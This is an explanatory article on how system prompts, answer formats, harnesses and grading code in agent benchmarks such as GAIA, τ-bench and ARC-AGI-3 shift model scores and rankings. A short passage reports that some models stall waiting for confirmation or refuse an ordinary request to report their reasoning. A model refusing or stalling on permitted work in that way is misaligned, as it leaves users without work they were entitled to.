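# System prompts, answer formats and tool instructions in AI agent benchmarks, and how they distort comparisons between models

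## What does a model see when it takes an agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark measures how well an AI system handles work involving several steps and outside tools. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. A task may be to find a fact on the web, fix a program or change a customer's order. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes run these benchmarks mainly to compare language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often publish the result as one percentage per model.

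A language model takes in text (often images too) and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into action. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. The surrounding software is called the *harness*, or "scaffold" in many sources, and consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and the code that extracts the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the output. Anthropic adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

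The model normally has no answer key and no access to the scoring code. It must work out the task, the available tools and the required answer format solely from the text that the harness supplies. The score therefore depends partly on wording and code that the evaluator chose.

### One question, from prompt to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presented a benchmark of 466 questions for general AI assistants. People find the questions simple but tedious, and each has one short correct answer. Human annotators got 92% right, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 15% with plugins. One task is to name the city where certain Vietnamese specimens ended up. The entomologist Kuznetzov described the specimens, and they appear in a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina.

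A run starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that set the model's role, rules and output format. GAIA's is about 130 words long. The *task prompt* follows, with the text of the individual question. In one GAIA question, it repeats part of the system prompt: "Just give me the city name without abbreviations."

A harness also typically gives the model each tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model does not see the tool's code. GAIA prescribes no tools, so whoever runs it chooses them. The *tool condition* of a run is the set of tools it makes available, requires or forbids. A *tool hint* is an instruction that encourages or directs the use of tools without changing which tools are available.

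GPT-4's result on this question depended on whether it had a browsing tool. Without web access, it replied that it could not browse and finished with "Unable to provide". With the tool, it wrote a search query, which the software ran on Bing, returning the results as text. GPT-4 then read a page whose title places the specimens in the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg. Every agent harness repeats some version of this loop. The model writes a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the text so far, and the model continues from the longer text. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The complete record is the *transcript*, and one attempt at one task is a *trial*.

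GPT-4's last line read "FINAL ANSWER: Saint Petersburg". The capitalised words are an *answer tag*, a fixed marker that the model must attach to its answer so that a program can find it. *Answer extraction* is the step that pulls the answer out of the surrounding text before grading. Some harnesses collect answers differently. For example, in the version of GAIA from EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the model typically submits its answer by calling a "submit" tool. A *format failure* occurs when a response is scored as wrong, whatever its content, because the answer is missing, misplaced or malformed.

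The last step is the *grader*, the logic that turns an answer into a score. Hugging Face, the company that hosts GAIA's leaderboard, publishes the function it uses. For an answer in words, the function removes spaces and punctuation and lowercases the text in both the answer and the reference answer (the "ground truth"), then checks whether the two strings are identical. "Saint Petersburg" becomes "saintpetersburg" and matches. If GPT-4 had copied the city's name as written in the page title, the function would have compared "stpetersburg" with "saintpetersburg" and returned false, even though the research would have been just as good.

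### GAIA's system prompt, clause by clause

The first clause assigns a role, "You are a general AI assistant", and the next asks the model to "Report your thoughts". The grading depends on neither, since Mialon and colleagues score only the final answer. Yet the request for thoughts may change how well the model works. *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, compared agents that wrote out a thought before each action with agents that wrote only the action. The thoughts consistently helped leading models of that year that wrote their tool calls as plain text, but adding a "think" function brought no gain for models with built-in tool calling.

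The prompt then specifies the answer's format. The model must finish with the "FINAL ANSWER" template, which Mialon and colleagues added to ease extraction. The answer must be a number, "as few words as possible", or a comma-separated list. The remaining rules cover spelling and punctuation, and the scoring code shows which of them matter.

| Rule in the prompt | What the scoring code does | Consequence |
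|---|---|---|
| No commas inside a number | Deletes commas if the reference answer is a single number | "5,876" passes for 5876 |
| No units such as a dollar or percent sign | Deletes those two signs and no other unit | "$90" passes for 90; "90 patients" fails |
| No articles | Leaves articles in place | "the parachute" fails for "parachute" |
| No abbreviations | Compares letter by letter | "St. Petersburg" fails for "Saint Petersburg" |
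| Digits "in plain text" | Never converts words to digits or back | "Apollo eleven" fails for "Apollo 11" |
| Lists follow the same rules, item by item | Splits at commas and semicolons, then compares items in order | "white, orange" fails for "orange, white" |

All these rules, including the template, exist because a program grades the answers by near-exact match. A human marker would readily accept "90 patients". Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, has a grader that tries an exact match first and, if that fails, uses a language model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Most of the spelling rules are unnecessary with such a grader. But with GAIA's own grader, the prompt has to include them for the marking to be fair, on the principle in Anthropic's guide that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks.

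The prompt and the scoring code don't always match. The code accepts a dollar sign, which the prompt forbids. Mialon and colleagues show GPT-4 scoring a point with "$89706.00" when asked for a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet. The clause on digits is ambiguous, since "plain text" could mean either "11" or "eleven". The mismatch is worse in a sample question about astronauts, which asks for a surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876", without the comma. The published function would split the correctly formatted answer "White; 5,876" into three items, find two in the reference and return false, but it would pass "White; 5876", which ignores the instruction to use commas.

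### What the leaderboard ranks

Mialon and colleagues intended the format to make results depend little on the evaluation setup. Their questions have short factual answers, and the model gets no worked examples whose number or wording could vary. They also reported that models of GPT-4's level follow the format easily. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* accordingly advises entrants to use the system prompt but does not require it. Entrants submit a file with a task identifier and an answer for each question, and can include the reasoning steps. The scoring function does not search for the "FINAL ANSWER" tag, so entrants have to extract the answers themselves, and the prompt cannot be identified from the answer.

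In practice the prompts varied, and Hugging Face's table of public entries from 2023 and 2024 has a column for them. GAIA's creators used the full prompt for plain GPT-4. The prompt for a system named Warm-up Act ended at "as few words as possible", leaving out the rules on numbers, strings and lists. The entry for a multi-agent system from Microsoft reads "Various system prompts". Other cells contain "None" or are blank.

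The harnesses varied far more than the prompts. In November 2023, GPT-4 Turbo alone answered 16 of the 165 public validation questions correctly (9.7%). By May 2024, an entry named AgentIM v1.1, listed with the same model, had answered 66 correctly (40%). Much of the gain presumably came from tools and planning, which the bare model lacked, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording. But it does mean that the leaderboard can't be read as a ranking of models. Adding a harness doesn't always help. On GAIA's middle level of difficulty, GPT-4 scored 2.6% alone and 0.4% inside AutoGPT, an early agent program. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and generation settings caused the lower score, though the gap amounts to about five of the 245 questions at that level.

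By 2026 an entry could contain several models. One from June 3, 2026 combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model from the Qwen family and a small Nemotron model. Together they scored 93.36% on the private test questions, slightly above the human figure from 2023, and that score can't be attributed to any one of them.

### How an early instruction shapes a long run

In a single-question test, the model reads the prompt and answers once, so failing to follow an instruction can spoil only that answer. In an agent run, each output becomes part of the input to the next step, so mistakes can "propagate and compound", as Anthropic puts it.

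In *τ-bench*, for example, the agent serves customers of an online shop, a second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the shop's database at the end with the one correct final state. The system prompt is the shop's policy. One rule allows the agent to call the exchange tool only once, after collecting all the items into a list. The rule ends in three exclamation marks, and the tool's own description repeats the limit. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, had the rule in its prompt from the start but exchanged the first item straight away. In the benchmark's code, the exchange function accepts only orders with the status "delivered", and a successful call changes the status to "exchange requested". The agent could therefore no longer exchange the second item, however well it handled the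 rest of the conversation.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a related mechanism called "trajectory amplification". The experiment removed parts of an agent's earlier reasoning from its context on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. The reduction in text processed was not proportional to the amount deleted, because the deletions also changed which tools the agent chose, how it recovered from errors and when it stopped. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment changed past reasoning rather than prompts, so it does not show how large the effect of a reworded instruction would be.

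### Differences in model, task and harness

Two runs of "the same benchmark" can differ in the model, the task or the harness. A model's name doesn't fully specify what was run, because the evaluator also chooses a version, a reasoning effort (how much the model deliberates before it answers) and a provider to run it on. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

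*InterCode*, a set of hacking challenges in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals collection, has examples of the other two kinds of difference, in the task and in the harness. The task differs because the maintainers leave out three challenges that Google DeepMind included in its own version. The harness changed in April 2026, when they replaced the default agent. If a model stops without calling a tool, the new agent adds a sentence reminding it to use the submit tool, which the maintainers noted might bias models toward submitting earlier. A table of scores would not show this change.

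Benchmarks differ in what belongs to the task and what belongs to the harness. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for running many agent benchmarks the same way, treats the instruction, tools and environment as parts of the benchmark and keeps the agent harness fixed. In GAIA, the tools belong to the harness. Inspect Evals' *GAIA* provides a command line, Python and a web browser by default, but another evaluator may provide different tools.

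A *confound* is a difference between two runs, other than the model, that could explain the difference in score. Comparisons between harnesses have the same problem when something besides the harness differs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA's 165 public questions with 14 models and two harnesses. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one harness with reasoning effort set to high, and 57.6% in the other without that setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside a single harness, scored 64.2% with the high setting and 56.4% without it, so reasoning effort alone could account for the whole seven-point gap between Claude Opus 4's scores.

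Some changes to the harness are deliberate. *Elicitation* is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. It may produce a *prompt addendum*, which is text that an evaluator adds to the standard prompt, usually for one model or model family. People disagree about whether this is fairer than giving every model the same prompt. A model's *prompt sensitivity* is how much its score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. A prompt change alters the gap between two models only if it moves their scores by different amounts, an effect called *model-prompt interaction*.

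*τ-bench* tested the effect of deleting the policy from the system prompt. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 56.8% and the older GPT-3.5 from 20.0% to 14.5%, so the gap between them hardly changed. In the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess, GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8% and GPT-3.5 only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which cut GPT-4o's lead from 22.4 points to 1.2. The policy contains information that the airline tasks require, so removing it is a much bigger change than rewording the prompt. GPT-3.5 lost little because it had made little use of the rules.

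## Why give every model the same system prompt, and is that fair?

The usual way to deal with a confound is to hold it constant. In an agent benchmark, every model would run with the same prompts, tools and control loop, so that two scores differ only because the models differ. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between models require this. A model may outscore another because it is the better agent, because it suits the harness better, or because it met an easier version of a live website, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

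As on GAIA, the harness can change a model's score by many points. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes both figures and compares gaps like this with the differences of two to four points between models that papers report as meaningful progress.

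Zhu and colleagues compare the arrangement they want to a wind tunnel. To compare two wing sections, engineers fix the density, temperature and speed of the air and change only the wing, rather than mounting the sections on different aircraft and flying them in different weather. This lets them measure the wing's own contribution, although the tunnel doesn't reproduce real flight.

### Task content and surrounding procedure

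Zhu and colleagues want to standardize the procedure around the task, meaning how the prompt tells a model to plan, what a tool call looks like, and how the harness displays earlier steps and reports errors. Prompts may still differ between benchmarks in their task content, the text that defines the test. A customer-service benchmark needs its shop policy, for example, and a function-calling benchmark needs its list of functions.

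Their main example is a pair of system prompts. One, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software functions correctly, is about 200 words long. It gives the format for a call and tells the model to point out when no function fits and to continue until it has met the user's request. The model has to decide how to break the task down. BFCL's designers kept the prompt bare so that they could judge all models by one standard, without the help of optimisation techniques.

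The prompt of smolagents, an open-source agent framework from Hugging Face, is about 2,000 words long, including its planning instructions. It explains the cycle of action and observation, gives four worked examples and sets rules, such as never repeating a call with the same inputs. It then tells the model to list the facts it has and the facts it needs, write a plan, and revise the plan partway through. Zhu and colleagues argue that anyone who reports results from different prompts as "the model's tool-use score" credits the model with the quality of the prompt without saying so.

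This comparison covers only the text of the prompts, though. Zhu and colleagues did not run one model on the same tasks under both prompts, so it doesn't show how much the extra 1,800 words change a model's score. Content and procedure also overlap in places. τ-bench's rule about collecting all the items before an exchange is part of the task, but it is also advice on what order to work in.

### What a shared prompt cancels

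Some algebra shows how much a shared prompt can achieve. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of a model in a harness as a sum of five terms. The same equation works with a prompt *p* in place of the harness:

score(m, p) = μ + a(m) + b(p) + c(m, p) + e

Here μ is the average over all the models and prompts tested. The model effect a(m) is model *m*'s average minus μ, and the prompt effect b(p) is prompt *p*'s average minus μ. The interaction c(m, p) is how much better or worse model *m* does with prompt *p* than those two effects predict, and e is random variation between runs.

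Suppose that models A and B both get prompt *p*. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

score(A, p) − score(B, p) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, p) − c(B, p)] + noise

Both scores include μ and b(p), so these terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A prompt that raises every model's score by five points therefore doesn't change the comparison. The interaction remains because it is specific to each combination of model and prompt. If B gets a different prompt *q*, the difference b(p) − b(q) also remains.

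Take a made-up example and ignore the noise. Under prompt 1, A scores 60 and B 55. Under prompt 2, A scores 62 and B 66. The overall average is 60.75. A averages 61 and B 60.5, so the model effects are +0.25 and −0.25. The two prompts average 57.5 and 64, which makes their effects −3.25 and +3.25. From these figures A should score 57.75 under prompt 1. It scores 60, so the interaction is +2.25, and in the other three cells it is also 2.25 in one direction or the other. An evaluator could compare the models in four ways:

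| Prompt for A | Prompt for B | A minus B | Due to the models | Due to the prompts | Due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +5 | +0.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | +0.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | +0.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +7 | +0.5 | +6.5 | 0 |

When the models get different prompts, the gap is −6 or +7, and almost all of it comes from the prompts. (The interaction cancels in those two rows only because the example has just two models and two prompts.) A shared prompt removes that error, but A still leads by five or trails by four, depending on which prompt the evaluator chose. If prompt 2 had raised both models' scores by two points, A would have led by five under either prompt.

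An evaluator who runs only one prompt can't tell these situations apart. A leaderboard that used only prompt 1 would report a five-point lead for A, with no sign that 4.5 of those points depend on the prompt. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that if a harness appears on just one benchmark, the data cannot separate its general effect from its interaction with that benchmark. Running more prompts only partly solves the problem, because the "model effect" is always an average over the prompts someone chose.

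### How large is the interaction?

In some experiments, most of the harness effect does cancel when every model uses the same harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, in each of the benchmark's four built-in harnesses. All three models did worst in ReAct, where the model writes a thought and then an action as plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks with built-in tool calling and 8 with ReAct, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 10 to 7, and GPT-4o went from 10 to 6. Sonnet beat Haiku by one task in both harnesses, but comparing Sonnet in ReAct with Haiku using tool calls would have put Haiku ahead by two. GPT-4o's slightly larger loss could easily be luck, because each model attempted the 15 tasks only once per harness.

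Wang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, testing five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. A shared harness would remove the harness's 12% but leave the interaction's 12%, which is half of the variation that harnesses introduce. The harnesses were whole products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which differ in tools and stopping rules as well as prompts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of prompt wording. No harness was best for every model, but the best harness's lead over the runner-up was clearly different from zero in only two of 20 comparisons.

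They also built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Removing the planning tool and its instructions and reminders lowered the browser-task score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 18 points, from a starting score of only 18%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at about 44%. The typical GPT-OSS run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63, so planning seems to have kept that model working on tasks that Qwen would continue without it. The planning text thus narrowed the gap between the two models, although both received the same text.

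*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that model effects spanned about 45 points, 5.2 times the range of harness effects, which spanned about nine. This is good evidence that changing the model usually matters more than changing the harness. But the regression estimates one effect per model and one per harness, so any interaction between them ends up in the error term.

Changing only the prompt has a smaller effect. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested three prompts on 15 models. The typical model's overall score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Part of that difference arose because more specific prompts raised the average score, and giving every model the same prompt would remove that part from the comparison. Other work suggests that the rest still matters. *Prompt-Model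 Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) lists earlier findings that agreement between models on which prompts work best is weak (0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1), and that the best template for one model doesn't carry over to another, even in the same family. An effect of this size can change the order of models with similar scores, but it won't lift a weak model above a strong one.

### Why identical instructions can favour one model

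Part of the interaction comes from conventions that models learn in training. Google trains its Gemini models to give a point on a screen with the vertical coordinate first, while other models put the horizontal one first. If a button lies 800 units across and 200 down, Gemini answers "200, 800". A harness that reads the first number as horizontal clicks in the wrong place, and the model fails the task even though it found the button. File editing has a similar problem because some models have learned to write patches and others to replace an exact string.

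Models also differ in how they make tool calls. The leading companies' models produce them in a structured form through each company's own interface, whereas many smaller models have to write them as text for the harness to parse. Zhu and colleagues note that some parsers reject a call with a stray comma, while others repair it. Giving every model the same tool definitions can also be impossible, because OpenAI's interface rejects a type of input that Google's accepts, and Google's forbids some features of the standard format. The evaluator must either use only features that every interface allows or write several versions of the definitions.

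Sometimes the common interface prevents a fair comparison. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* states that tool calling with that model requires the Responses API, the company's newer interface. A harness built on the older Chat Completions interface, which most providers imitate, therefore can't run GPT-6.2 as a tool-using agent. In an extreme case mentioned in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one.

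Developers also advise customers to rewrite their prompts for each new model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to separate guides for the company's recent models and tells readers to test a technique measured on one model before applying it to another. For example, it says that wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", which was meant for models that used tools too rarely, may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. In advice quoted by Tom's Guide, Google recommends concise prompts for Gemini 3 because the model may over-analyse elaborate ones.

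Other advice is directly relevant to benchmark scores. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and supplies a paragraph that tells it to continue. A model that waits will fail the task in a benchmark where nobody replies. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns against instructions to repeat or explain the model's internal reasoning in its answer. These can trigger a refusal, after which some systems pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If GAIA's request to "Report your thoughts" triggers a refusal, a sentence that is harmless for most models would lower Fable 5's score or give it a score that partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

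Long prompts may also have become less useful. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Older models had needed many of the deleted rules. Without them, for example, Claude's code comments were often wrong. A shared prompt that included these rules would therefore help the older models and do little for the newer ones.

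All this advice comes from companies with products to sell, and very little of it includes numbers. Still, it complicates Zhu and colleagues' recommendation of smolagents as the reference harness. The smolagents prompt is long, with worked examples and a set planning procedure, much like the prompts that Anthropic and Google now tell customers to trim. Giving every model this prompt would make the comparison consistent, but the prompt would still suit some models better than others.

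### Three ways to choose the prompts

| Design | What the evaluator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Runs every model with the same instructions and harness | Which model does best under these conditions? |
| Best prompt for each model | Looks for the strongest prompt and harness for each model | How much can each model do? |
| Equal tuning | Gives each model the same optimisation method, data and budget | Which model is best after a given amount of work on the prompt? |

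**Giving every model one shared prompt** takes the least work, is the easiest design to repeat, and prevents anyone from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. Zhu and colleagues defend this design, as does the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The Decoder reports that the official leaderboard used an identical system prompt for all models and no custom harnesses. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for the task. A test with Duke University supports this reasoning. In a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

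On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% under OpenAI's own settings. According to the website Noqta, OpenAI argued that the official score didn't measure the model at all, because the harness conflicted with how the company had built it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, so the settings determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above or below it. Opus 5 might also have scored higher under settings chosen by Anthropic, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses two harnesses. The standard one carries forward notes that the model selects, while a "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

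One objection to a fixed harness is that it would slow innovation in agent design. Zhu and colleagues reply that companies should keep changing every part of their products, as Formula 1 teams do with their cars, but that comparing models requires a fixed harness, just as comparing engines requires a fixed chassis. This seems right, as long as readers don't mistake the result for a ranking of the products.

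Another objection is that repeatable tests are less realistic, because they have to replace the live world with a frozen copy. Zhu and colleagues accept this loss and compare such a test to a written exam. It can't cover everything a job involves, but it gives comparable marks, and somebody who fails it is unlikely to do well in practice. They show the benefit with three web tasks, including naming the current headmaster of a school. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same prompt and tools each time, found the answer in eight steps from saved pages. On the live web, the school's site refused every request and the model ran out of steps. The analogy is less convincing for prompts and interfaces. A candidate who fails because of the answer sheet's layout may still do the job well, and OpenAI makes this kind of complaint about ARC-AGI-3.

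One argument for giving each model the prompt that suits it best is that a single plain harness could greatly understate what a model can do. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Epoch AI considers a standardised harness usually enough for comparing models, and names mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness for coding tasks. To find out what AI can do at the frontier, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. Companies that build products routinely adapt their harness to each model. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, spends weeks adapting its harness to a model's "strengths and quirks".

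*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. It tried five prompting methods on six models and scored each model with the best of them. Average accuracy rose by 6%, and the order of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. Some gaps narrowed and others widened. Qwen3 4B, a small open model that had come last on every benchmark under the standard prompt, improved its average rank from 6 to 5.14. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed first but gained less than the smaller open models. The standard prompt had apparently exaggerated the gap between the top and bottom models.

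Reporting only a model's best result also inflates its score through luck. Suppose a model's true score is 60% with any of five prompts, and noise gives each run's score a standard deviation of about two points. The best of five runs will then average about 62.3%. An equally able model tested with only one prompt will average 60% and appear about two points worse. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares using one harness for all ten of its models with choosing one for each, and guards against this bias by measuring the gain on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice.

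Another problem is that some models may get more tuning than others. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means adjusting the harness until the score on that particular test goes up. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a mild version of this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The ranking changed noticeably when one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, so a developer can distort a leaderboard by tuning only its own model's prompt.

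Running each model in its own company's agent does not remove the problem, because more engineering has gone into some of these products than others. Zhu and colleagues also reject running all models in one such product. Companies tune their agents to their own models, so the score of a competitor's model in Claude Code or Codex partly reflects how well it "tolerates a stack designed for someone else's". This objection is sound, but it also applies, less strongly, to any shared harness, including a neutral one.

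Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, defend the middle course of tuning the prompt equally for every model. Most of them work at SAP, a business software company, and they take the position of a firm choosing a model for an application. Such a firm will improve the prompt for whichever model it picks, so scores with an untuned prompt don't measure how well the model will perform in that application. Sadjoli and colleagues call testing with one fixed prompt "model-centric" and testing with tuned prompts "application-centric".

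In the experiment, the same automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for each of five models on eight datasets, three public and five from SAP. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4o criticised the current instructions and suggested changes, based on at most 15 training examples. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples. The final scores came from separate test questions. Sadjoli and colleagues then compared the models' rankings before and after the rewriting with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.23. The ranking barely changed on a task of sorting user requests into three types (0.95), but it partly reversed on questions to a product consultant (−0.40). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open-weight model with only eight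 billion parameters replaced a large company's closed model in first place.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of tuning. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.8, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the rankings change by chance. All five models are anonymous and date from 2024, none is a reasoning model, and no task involved a long agent run. The tuned prompt sometimes lowered the score, so equal tuning does not guarantee that each model performs near its best.

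It is also hard to say what "equal" means. An expensive model costs more to optimise for the same number of steps, and gets fewer attempts for the same money. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions for all five models, and its style of instruction may suit some better than others. The starting prompt matters too, because a model that already works well with it has less to gain. An evaluator who uses this design has to choose the optimiser, the budget and the starting prompt, and each choice can affect models differently, just as a prompt does.

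## How does an answer tag work, and when does it lose a correct answer?

An evaluator needs a program to find the answer in each response. In many benchmarks that program is a few lines of pattern matching, and it can change a score by more than most changes to the prompt's wording do. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models run in April and May 2026. On one benchmark, a model's saved responses scored 0.3% under one marking method and 80.0% under another.

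### From the instruction to the grade

Extraction starts with the instruction that tells the model where to put its answer, as GAIA's "FINAL ANSWER" template does. The wording of this instruction can stop a model from giving an answer. CyberMetric, one of the audited benchmarks, tells the model to always return "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Google's open-weight Gemma-4 copied out "ANSWER: X" on 404 of 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, returned nothing on 490. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. These responses contained no answers, so no parser could have extracted one. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, both models produced valid responses.

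The program then searches the response, usually with a *regular expression*, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. For MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the pattern is the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. *ABCD* (2026) used a close variant of this pattern. Most models matched it in over 95% of their responses, but two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70–80%, mainly because of slips such as missing spaces, which a human marker would hardly notice.

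A long response may contain several matches, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. Taking the first match can select the wrong answer when a model discusses the options before it decides. On the SECURE benchmark, the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged often copied out the list of options. SECURE's designers released no extractor, so Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct one. It took the first option letter in the response, which was the "A" at the top of the copied list.

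Taking the last match solves that problem but creates another if the model keeps writing after its answer. In CTI-Bench, models are supposed to give a CVSS vector, a coded string that rates how severe a software flaw is, on the last line of the response. The benchmark's code accepts the last vector anywhere in the response, whereas the code of AthenaBench, a similar benchmark, checks only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same responses. The rules gave different results for 30.4% of the 7,142 responses in which at least one of them found a vector. They never disagreed on GPT-5.4's responses but disagreed on 96.5% of Primus-Merged's. In one case, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then continued with unrelated text, so CTI-Bench's rule marked the answer correct and AthenaBench's found no answer.

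If the main pattern finds nothing, many extractors try weaker ones. For GSM8K's school mathematics problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then for a boxed number, then for "the answer is". If all three fail, it takes the last standalone number in the response. Fewer than 0.1% of responses were unparseable, but the last rule makes such a low rate almost inevitable because nearly every response to a mathematics problem contains a number.

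The next step, *normalisation*, removes differences that shouldn't matter. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) standardises spacing, punctuation, units, fractions and percentages, then compares each answer using a rule for its type, with a small tolerance for numbers where appropriate. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a program to parse mathematical answers as algebra, so different ways of writing the same expression can match.

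Last comes the grade. RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, includes three marking rules and doesn't specify which is the official one. *Exact match* requires the whole response to equal the reference answer. *Prefix match* requires only that the response begin with it, and *pattern search* looks for an option letter in the text. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same saved responses:

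| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

With the models unchanged, Foundation-Sec beats Llama-3.3 by 18 points under exact match and loses to it by seven under the other two scoring rules. Primus-Merged typically gives the right letter and then explains it, which exact match counts as wrong.

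When the extractor finds no answer in a response, evaluators usually mark the response wrong. *ABCD* picks an option at random instead, and some of the audited benchmarks drop the question from the total. Dropping questions can greatly inflate a score. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the category of a software weakness, the extractor could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Marking the other 998 wrong would have given it 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's performance on the task. It scored 70.9% once Berriche and colleagues had standardised the prompt format, generation settings and marking.

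### How the better model can lose

A simple formula describes the damage from lost answers:

measured accuracy ≈ *c* × *e*

Here *c* is the share of tasks on which the model reaches the correct answer, and *e* is the share of those answers that the program extracts.

In a made-up example, two models attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Model A answers 72% of them correctly, and the program can extract 99% of its correct answers. Model B answers 76% correctly, but the program can extract only 92% of those answers, perhaps because B often adds a closing remark.

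| Model | Correct answers | Extracted correct answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 713 | 71.3% |
| B | 760 | 699 | 69.9% |

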